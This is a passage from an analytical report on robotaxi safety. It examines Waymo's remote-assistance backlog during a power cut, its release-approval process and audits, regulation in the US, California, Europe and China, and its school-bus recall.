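The solution is a wait of about 1.7 minutes, with about 230 cars waiting at any moment. That would be a nuisance but not a disaster. If each request takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, perhaps because junctions full of stopped vehicles take longer to understand, the agents can answer only 70 requests a minute. The wait rises to about 14 minutes, and nearly 1,000 cars are waiting at any moment. More than 400 of these are in cities where the lights are working, because all the cars share the same agents.

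Waymo says it plans staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, and projections of trips and mileage. This works well if the cars run into trouble independently. With an average of 3,000 independent requests an hour, the typical random variation is √3,000, or about 55, so even 3,300 requests in an hour would be extremely unusual. The variation shrinks relative to the total as the fleet grows. Fifty spare agents would seem like plenty on every ordinary day.

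A power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, so their requests for help arrive together. A larger fleet makes this worse, since more cars will be in the city when the power fails. Flooding, an earthquake or a faulty software update could have the same effect. A company therefore has to plan for the worst hour it can reasonably foresee, and past averages are a poor guide to that hour if nothing like it has happened yet.

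Hiring more agents would help only up to a point. In the example, 85 agents could answer 10,200 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, but 170 would be needed if each request took a minute. Preventing the requests is cheaper. If one person confirms that a district has lost power, the company can tell every car there, and agents no longer have to answer hundreds of requests. Waymo's update does something like this by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively".

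This remedy removes a human check. Waymo told Markey that early requests for help add a layer of safety. If so, the cars now make these crossings with less protection than before; otherwise, they had been blocking streets while waiting for answers they did not need. The 7,000 crossings would be good evidence on this point if Waymo published how often the agents had told a car not to go.

The order in which agents answer requests can matter as much as the number of agents. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent clears the car at the back first, it still can't move until someone deals with the car in front, and it may soon have to send another request. Smith suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could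 cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo has not said whether poor sorting lengthened the delays in San Francisco.

Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and cars blocking the road. They wanted to involve local officials, who know the streets and have little power over the companies. The 53-minute wait on the hotline supports their proposal, since a joint exercise with the city's dispatchers might well have exposed the problem in advance.

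### When no answer comes

A power cut can also disable mobile networks. Smith first guessed that the San Francisco cars had lost their connections, but Waymo later described a backlog of requests, which implies that many were getting through.

The difference matters because the companies' public assurances are mostly about lost connections. During a backlog, the connection works but no answer arrives, so a rule that makes the car pull over when it loses the signal may never take effect. The car also needs a limit on how long it will wait for an answer before it gets out of the way. The requirement in Aurora's letter that a truck stay safe without an answer covers both situations. Waymo did not say in its account of the power cut whether its cars had a limit on waiting.

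Even a car that times out while waiting for help may stop in a bad place. Smith has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. He writes that a car is level 4 if, while waiting for help, it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car then depends on a person to get it out of that situation.

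A human driver at a dark junction can see a fire engine in the mirror and move aside without asking anyone. Videos of blocked fire trucks suggest that some of the Waymo cars could not or did not do this. Waymo could point out that the roads were gridlocked that evening and that many human drivers were also standing in traffic lanes, which may excuse some of the stops.

### Taking control of an unfamiliar scene

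Remote driving carries a further danger because the operator has to understand the scene well enough to steer through it. Tesla's operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph, but they watch a queue of requests and connect only when the software assigns them a car, so they have not been watching the scene before they join.

Direct control is a last resort, so the operator has some time to study the scene first, but the scene is likely to be difficult. The company says its system checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands, and detects inattentive operators. The company doesn't say in its letter whether the car will still brake by itself for an obstacle the operator has missed.

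If it doesn't, safety depends mostly on the speed limit. Suppose the operator needs 0.9 seconds to react, transmitting the video and the command takes 0.3 seconds in total, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 10 mph the car needs about 6.8 metres to stop, compared with 5.4 metres if the same person were in the driver's seat. At 2 mph it needs only 1.1 metres. Driving slowly therefore greatly reduces the danger, although a car can still crush a foot or back into a low post at 2 mph.

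Markey's office takes its figure of 300 milliseconds of delay from a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, who had 28 people drive in a simulator with different delays and found that they already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds. The sample is small, and the experiment tested how well people steer with delayed video, which is a different skill from working out what is happening in a street they have just been shown. The Austin agent, for example, did not have to steer but misread a stationary bus.

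Tesla logs every remote action and reviews selected sessions each week, so it should know how often its operators have had collisions or near misses. Those figures would be better evidence than any simulator could provide, but Tesla did not give them to Markey.

### After a crash

A self-driving car that has hit someone should normally leave the traffic lane, but in October 2023 doing so badly hurt a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver struck her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 cars.

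Remote staff could have helped only if the car had stayed still until someone had looked. Instead, the software pulled the car over automatically, based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened, and the woman was where the sensors could not show her properly. A person with camera footage of the impact would have had a reasonable chance of realising that she might be under the car.

Waymo wrote in its letter that it designed its system to alert an operator to a possible collision within about 100 milliseconds, but that the car will pull over "with or without" the operator's confirmation. No one can look at the video and understand it in a tenth of a second, so if the car moves off at once, the operator will know about the crash immediately but won't be able to prevent a mistake like Cruise's.

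Waymo's car behaved differently in Santa Monica in January 2026, when, according to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting the girl. A remote agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This sequence was much safer because the girl had already walked to the kerb and a person was involved before the car moved again. It seems inconsistent with the letter's description of a car that pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. Waymo may have a separate rule for pedestrians, but none appears in the letter.

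## How test results become permission to operate

Before each release, a company has scores in simulated emergencies, results from replayed drives and track tests, road miles with an operator aboard, and the records of its remote staff. This evidence does not combine into a single number, so someone has to judge whether all of it shows that the cars are safe enough. In the United States, the company itself mostly makes that judgment, although California also requires it to apply for permits.

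### How Waymo decides

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company makes a formal decision before upgrading the software, making a major hardware change, taking the operator out of the car, or greatly expanding the operating domain. Each decision covers one version of the system in one kind of service. A car cleared for residential streets with 25 mph limits may need a different analysis before it can use faster roads.

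The 2020 paper describes Waymo's methods but does not list the criteria for approval. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, give twelve:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards in the hardware, the driving and the operation of the service, and reduced those above a set risk target |
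| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each written requirement, and how risky any failures are |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software compares with a reference driver in emergencies that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
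| Impeded progress | How often and for how long cars stop or slow down improperly, or need someone to fetch them |
| Rules of the road | Scores in traffic-law tests, and how often cars break the law on the road or in simulated deployments |
| Vulnerable road users | Results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the other criteria |
| High-severity assessment | Whether tests cover the foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
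| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low", and engineers are resolving it on time |
| Field safety | Whether the company notices new dangers in the running service and acts on them |

Simulation contributes to most of the criteria that concern driving. The predicted collision rate, for example, combines real collisions with those that would have happened if an operator had not taken over.

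Remote assistance has no criterion of its own among the twelve. It is part of operating the service, which four of the criteria cover (system safety, verification, risk management and field safety), and Waymo reviews its operational readiness separately. But none of the twelve includes the most obvious measure, how often remote staff give a wrong answer.

The criterion for impeded progress applies most directly to the San Francisco power cut, but an average rate would barely reflect such an event. The fleet now drives 50 million miles a quarter, so 1,600 long stops in one evening would add only one stop per 31,000 miles to the quarterly rate. To detect such an event, Waymo would have to look at its worst hours as well as its averages.

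### Who approves a release

Each method has an expert owner who runs it, recommends its targets and reports on every candidate release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. In 2020 its members were executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

The board also approves the targets, and Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation. This makes it harder for managers to lower a target after seeing a disappointing score.

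The board can approve a release with conditions. It can leave dense fog out of the operating domain, send the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in a familiar city than in a new one. A mileage cap limits expected harm, which is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose engineers think a release will cause one serious injury every 2 million to 20 million miles. If the board allows 200,000 miles at first, the expected number of serious injuries is at most 0.1. If the whole fleet used the release for a week, the expected number could be as high as two.

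No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that one event can block a release, and has done so, but that a single failing indicator seldom decides the matter. They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks in one calculation. That seems right, since there is no obvious way to weigh a software bug against a stranded car. But it leaves a great deal to the board's judgement, and an outsider cannot tell how much a poor result on one criterion counted against good results on others.

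The paper gives no targets either, explaining that the industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a summary for the public, likewise says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. Waymo could still publish the targets it uses now, as it has published the pass rule for its collision avoidance tests.

### "Unreasonable risk" and "better than a human"

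The board's standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes from the standards that carmakers use. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". A company makes this standard testable by choosing acceptance criteria, such as a comparison with human crash rates, and setting a target for each.

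Being safer than a human driver is a narrower test. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), by Philip Koopman and a colleague, calls this a positive risk balance. The usual measure is a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars.

A fleet could pass that test and still pose an unreasonable risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, and driverless cars doing the same driving would kill 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but twice as many pedestrians would die. Koopman's later paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), lists this kind of risk transfer among the reasons why a lower net risk is not enough. It also lists negligence. Few parents would accept a fleet that drove past loading school buses, even if it went years without hitting a child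 and its crash rate looked fine.

Waymo agrees that averages are not enough. It combines them with criteria for single events, so it does not accept dangerous behaviour in a particular situation just because the overall crash rate is good. It also rejects two easy ways of comparing a self-driving car with human drivers. Passing an ordinary driving test shows only basic skills, and never being drunk or sleepy shows only that the car avoids the faults of drivers at their worst.

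The drawback of the broader standard is its vagueness. Nobody can look up society's moral concepts, so each company has to decide what is acceptable on the public's behalf until the public or a regulator settles the question.

### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a decision so that other people can check it. The main standard for self-driving vehicles is UL 4600, from the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, a company that Koopman co-founded. UL 4600 requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment. It lists topics the case must address but does not prescribe a design process or format, so two companies could follow it and produce very different documents.

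Waymo builds one branch of its case for each method. Every branch has to show that the criterion is a reasonable one and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Favarò and colleagues publish only the outline of the branch for collision avoidance testing. With details from Kusano and colleagues added, it would run roughly like this:

1. **Goal:** The ride service poses no unreasonable risk.
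2. **Hazard:** The car might respond badly when another road user creates an emergency.
3. **Criterion:** In every group of test scenes, the software does at least as well as the attentive model driver.
4. **Why the criterion is reasonable:** The model driver is always sober and looking at the hazard, which no real person manages all the time.
5. **Why the evidence is credible:** Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenes, compared about 70 scenarios with track tests, and repeated the evaluation to see how much the scores varied.
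6. **Limitations:** The tests cover only the responder role, and only a car with nothing broken.
7. **Counter-argument:** Waymo could have chosen a different benchmark, such as an average driver, and has to explain why it did not.

The last two entries, limitations and rejected alternatives, are there to counter confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. To fill in these entries, they at least have to look for weaknesses.

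These limitations also leave some questions for another branch to answer. In Santa Monica, investigators are asking whether the car should have approached the school more slowly, which the collision avoidance branch cannot settle. Favarò and colleagues mention a rule that limits speed where something blocks the view, as an example of how a company can reduce a hazard, but they do not say whether Waymo's cars follow it. Waymo has not published its full safety case, which would presumably show this.

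Aurora has published the framework of its safety case for driverless trucks as a tree of claims in goal structuring notation. The top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and each of these has its own subclaims.

Waymo uses tables written in ordinary language instead of a tree, mainly because its staff find them easier to use and maintain. Critics say a tree can encourage confirmation bias because writers feel prompted to fill every box with support. Favarò and colleagues admit that the same criticism may apply to Waymo's tables.

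Aurora's tree shows outsiders more of what the company thinks it has to prove, while Waymo has explained more about who makes the decision. Neither company has published the evidence underlying its argument, and Favarò and colleagues themselves point out that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

Waymo has had outsiders check parts of this process. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had completed two audits over several months.

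One audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, including how staff formulate claims and find evidence for them. The auditors read the company's policies and interviewed employees to check that employees followed them. They compared the process with the AVSC's guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for this kind of argument. The other audit, which Waymo described to Senator Markey, checked the training and work of remote assistance staff against the AVSC's 2023 guide.

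Waymo says it met the guidance in every case. It has not published the audit reports, so the public cannot tell whether the auditors found any weaknesses, how many employees they interviewed, or which requests for help they watched. The announcement contains no crash rates, error rates or response times.

Interviews and a site visit make it harder for a company to ignore its written procedures. But this kind of audit establishes whether staff follow a recognised practice, not whether the practice keeps people safe. The safety-case audit also did not determine whether Waymo's targets are strict enough.

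Two months after Waymo announced the audit result for remote assistance, an agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its programme for working with police and fire crews. A year later, emergency staff in San Francisco spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. The auditors had not tested how often agents make mistakes or how the hotline copes with a power cut, so neither failure proves that they did poor work.

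### Can a company judge itself?

Koopman, the lead author of UL 4600, has long argued that developers should conform to safety standards and accept independent oversight. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* gives a good reason to do so. A company has to decide whether to deploy its cars before it knows whether they will be safer than human drivers, so the paper proposes basing trust on a practicable amount of testing, sound engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from experience on the road. Much of that concerns the company's own conduct, which its managers are badly placed to assess, especially when a delay would cost them money.

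Waymo replies that it separates the roles. Certified safety experts who did not develop the methods write the safety case. The owners of the methods check that it describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also argues that judging the system requires people who know it well, and that its road data later show whether the predictions were right.

These precautions should catch honest mistakes. They are less convincing as protection against commercial pressure because everyone involved works for Waymo, and the outside auditors examined only the process. Road data help once a fleet is large, but they are available only after the release. The argument about expertise is stronger, but it supports giving an outside assessor full access to Waymo's experts and results rather than leaving the decision to Waymo alone.

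### American federal law

US federal law mostly leaves companies to judge whether their vehicles are safe to operate. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA does not approve driving software in advance, so companies do not submit simulation results for its approval. The agency can investigate later, demand information and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect.

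Favarò and colleagues argue that federal law already requires the absence of unreasonable risk, because the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety includes it. But a company does not have to show NHTSA that its vehicles meet this standard before releasing them. In 2021, responding to the agency's request for ideas about a framework for self-driving cars, Waymo proposed requiring manufacturers to prepare a detailed safety case, which they would initially certify themselves. Companies would have had to write down their reasoning, but no one outside the company would have had the power to reject it.

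Senator Markey's proposed standards for latency, location and qualifications would cover remote staff rather than driving software. Until Congress passes such a bill, the rules on remote staff depend largely on the state.

### California's permits

California requires more than federal law does. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the rules the DMV adopted on 28 April as the most significant change since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Some of the rules took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

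A company has to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Applicants also have to submit a structured safety case that covers hardware, software and operational readiness.

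The 50,000-mile requirement for cars is very weak evidence by itself. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. At the Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, human drivers would have an 86% chance of completing it without a crash, and a fleet that crashed ten times as often would have a 22% chance. The requirement can weed out software plainly unfit for the road, but the safety case has to rely on simulation, track tests and longer road testing to show anything more.

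This lets the DMV question simulation evidence that federal regulators would normally see only in an investigation. How well it can do so depends largely on whether it has enough specialists, since a safety case can contain a great many claims.

The rules also set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* applies the state's standards to commercial services as well as tests. The distinction between advising a car and driving it therefore matters less in California than in the companies' letters to Markey, since staff who only advise also have to meet a standard.

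Several other rules respond to trouble that police and fire crews have had with robotaxis:

- Companies must provide a two-way communication link with a response time of 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.
- Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance when a car commits a moving violation. Officers in San Bruno had stopped a car for an illegal U-turn and found no driver to cite.

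The 30-second rule would have applied to the hotline in San Francisco. Ordering cars out of a district without power might also have helped, though a car stuck in gridlock cannot leave even if the order arrives quickly.

The DMV can also restrict a company without suspending its permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was one such restriction. These limits are probably more useful than a choice between allowing and banning a service, because the regulator can act on a specific fault while the cars keep working elsewhere.

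According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a robotaxi company needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission as well as the DMV, and the new rules don't change the commission's requirements. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, but Waymo still had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

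California's Senate Bill 1246 also lets local authorities fine a company if its car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is $10,000 and that the law requires stronger operator support from 2028.

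Thirty minutes is a long time for a fire engine to wait, so the fine will not apply to most delays that could be fatal. The fine is also small for a company that sells half a million rides a week. The threat of having its fleet cut or losing its permit is likely to matter more to the company.

### Approval in Europe and China

European governments generally approve a type of vehicle before companies can sell or operate it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways with a person in the driving seat, with the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline. The review criticises this combination because it leaves unclear how an authority should deal with anything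 accident statistics do not capture. Only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operating domain.

The EU regulation allows a manufacturer to offer simulated tests as evidence if it shows the approval authority that its simulator is credible for that purpose. UN experts have proposed a similar assessment, whose results would go to the developer's auditor. These checks address a weakness in the American system, where Waymo judges its own simulator. The EU regulation also allows remote staff to assist a vehicle but not to drive it.

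Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres. If the car loses its connection to the supervisor, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In Brettin and colleagues' construction site example, this could be hard if the connection fails halfway through a manoeuvre the supervisor has just approved.

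Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard for self-driving cars at the level of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. It requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge of the car. Companies commit a crime if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold information the law requires. Managers responsible for a dishonest safety case would therefore face a personal risk, which may do more than another internal reviewer to keep a company's judgement honest.

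The Chinese transport ministry's 2023 guidelines set a minimum of one remote operator for every three fully automated taxis running without staff aboard in designated areas. Regulators have reportedly relaxed this rule since. An inspector can easily check such a ratio, but it would have required Waymo to have 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, instead of 70.

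## What happens when deployed cars make mistakes

Engineers can learn from a mistake on the road what their tests missed, if somebody notices it. The company then has to find the cause, change the software, test the change and send it to the whole fleet. If the mistake comes from a safety defect, the company must also file a recall with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall seldom requires a workshop visit, because the company owns the cars and can update them over the air.

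### From an incident to a repair

In outline, the repair of a driving fault goes like this:

1. The car records something odd, a rider complains, or the police send a ticket.
2. If there was a crash that meets the federal criteria, the company reports it to NHTSA.
3. Engineers reconstruct the event from the car's log and run the old software on it, to see whether the simulated car makes the same mistake.
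4. They turn the event into a test scenario and vary it, for example by moving a school bus or hiding its lights.
5. They change the software until it passes the new scenes.
6. They run regression tests, which repeat older scenarios to check that the change has not broken anything that used to work.
7. The company sends the software to some of its cars, then to the rest.
8. If it decides that there was a safety defect, it files a recall.

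At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or order a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The Safety Board, which also approves releases, decides whether to file a recall.

A robotaxi company can file a recall after it has already updated its cars. Waymo filed its school-bus recall 23 days after it had finished the update. Federal law then requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, as Alex Ansley, who heads recall management at NHTSA, told the company about a later recall. These reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which matters when owners have to bring millions of cars to a dealer. But a robotaxi company can reach 100% before it files, and that figure doesn't show whether the remedy works.

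### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and let companies leave out crashes with very little damage.

NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica collision five days after the crash, citing a report made under the order as the prompt. In the school-bus case, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 without hitting anyone, and NHTSA learned of it from the news. It opened an investigation on 17 October, 25 days after the event, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

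If there was no crash, the order doesn't require anyone to report a traffic violation, a near miss, a car that blocks a fire engine, a car that enters a closed lane, or a wrong answer from a remote agent. NHTSA can ask for such events once it has opened an investigation, but it must first know that there is something to investigate. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of questions to Waymo, the agency asked for video of school-bus incidents that were "not reportable under the SGO" as well as those that were.

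Austin's school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass while the stop arm is out. No bus driver had reported a Waymo, and the school district found the company's violations only when it searched its video after the Atlanta case, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls the recorded cases the tip of an iceberg, since many districts have no such cameras. Authorities elsewhere probably did miss some violations, but Waymo could count them all because every one of its cars has cameras.

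### The school-bus violations

The Atlanta car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. According to a passage quoted by The Autopian, Waymo told Reuters that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

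In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo gave a different explanation for the wider problem. Its cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then wrongly treated some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. The feature for making way was older, but Waymo says it caused this behaviour only after the release, which is the kind of side effect that regression tests are meant to catch.

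The Austin totals in the table and the start of the school year come from the district, and the account of the wrong remote advice comes from the NTSB. The other entries come from NHTSA's documents and Waymo's recall report.

| Date | Event | Violations in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins | |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the faulty release broadly | |
| 22 September | Atlanta incident; first event that Waymo traces to the fault | |
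| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation | |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix | |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing it | 14 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing it | 19 |
| 1 December | | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after wrong remote advice | 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles | Not published |

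Waymo repaired its fleet eight weeks after the first event it knew of. Its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses, so Waymo's own monitoring did work. But the cars kept driving at school times while the engineers worked on the problem.

On 20 November Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025) describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Four days after the demand, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but said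 it would not suspend service, because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

### Did the violations become rarer?

The district's lawyers pointed out that five of the first 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote in a letter that updates were in place. Their complaint about the letter is fair, but the five violations are weak evidence about the updated software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the latest of the 19 to 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old release.

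The five violations recorded between the update and 12 January are better evidence. According to a district spokesman cited in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the twentieth citation came after the update. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the next four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

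Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement", but the Austin counts don't show whether this is true. The district had put the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. If about three of the eight weeks after the update were holidays, the five violations happened over about five weeks, or about one a week. At the earlier rate, five weeks would bring 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

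NHTSA has a larger, confidential count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency found "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes all 19 of the early Austin cases, at least 20 others must have happened after that date, far more than the five in the district's figures to mid-January.

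Although most of the incidents came after the repair, it may have greatly reduced their rate, because the periods before and after it differ in length. It did not eliminate the problem. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the repair was complete. If NHTSA then counted the same number of incidents over nine school months, the monthly rate would have fallen by 78%.

The recall query is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to a new or wider recall. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has had no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, so citations are a less complete measure than the data Waymo could supply. NHTSA has asked how many times each car has encountered a stopped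 school bus. Dividing the number of violations by that figure would largely settle whether the cars improved.

### Are people any better?

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations when it counted 24 by Waymo cars, or about one in 300. If Waymo accounts for less than a third of one percent of the traffic around school buses, its cars pass them illegally at a higher rate than human drivers do. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the company gave no figures in its report.

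Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo with human drivers, saying that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair because a person drives one car and Waymo drives a fleet, but the difference he identified is real. A fine makes one person more careful, while all the cars in a fleet share the same fault until engineers remove it. Parking tickets show the same pattern, with over three-quarters of Waymo's tickets in Austin having a single cause, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). But one good repair can remove such a habit from every car within days.

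### How Waymo tested the repair

Waymo wrote only that it deployed the hotfix after "successful validation". It did not say how many bus encounters it simulated, what kinds of bus or street it included, or what counted as a pass. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for every related test and simulation, so the agency may know much more than the public.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the one outside account of a physical test. In early December, after the repair, the Austin district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, in what it called a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that two or three more violations followed.

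The company's description is revealing. The recalled fault lay in how the software reasoned about being in the way, and recordings of light patterns would not help much with that. They would help a car that had trouble recognising that the lights were on. Other evidence also points to more than one fault:

- Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, up to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, which leaves at least seven unaccounted for.
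- Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad. Any in May came three months before the release that Waymo blames.
- Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop for the bus at all, whereas the recall concerns cars that stopped or were stopping and then drove on.
- On 12 January, a car asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals, so its own software was unsure.

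Waymo may have fixed the fault described in the recall while its cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. If so, the mistake was to treat one cause as though it explained most of the violations. Waymo did include other changes to behaviour around school buses in the same update, but it did not describe them.

### What the repeat violations imply about simulation

These cases could have happened even if Waymo's simulator is accurate. Suppose the recalled fault caused 60% of the violations. Engineers could reproduce it perfectly in simulation, remove it, and correctly confirm that it was gone, but the other 40% would continue because the test covered only that fault. To predict the January case, engineers would need to test more than the software and also simulate remote agents who sometimes give wrong answers.

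The violations suggest that Waymo's tests of school-bus behaviour were inadequate, both before the August release and before the hotfix. Rarity is no excuse, since Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted by Blad). If 3,000 of these involve a stopped bus, engineers could test a new release on one week's recordings. If it passed no bus illegally, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Log replay suits this test because the correct behaviour is to stand still, so the simulated car stays close to where the real one was.

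Even this test is limited, because at 3,000 encounters a week, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 would still allow almost three violations a week across the country. Engineers would need about 50 weeks of recordings to rule out a rate of one in 50,000, but Waymo has been collecting them for years.

The test also needs a scoring rule that detects the fault. The collision avoidance tests don't penalize a simulated car for passing a loading bus if it touches no one. Waymo's separate criterion for traffic law should cover this case, but the company has not explained why cars repeatedly passed loading buses while running a release that met its criteria.

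### Closed freeways and flooded roads

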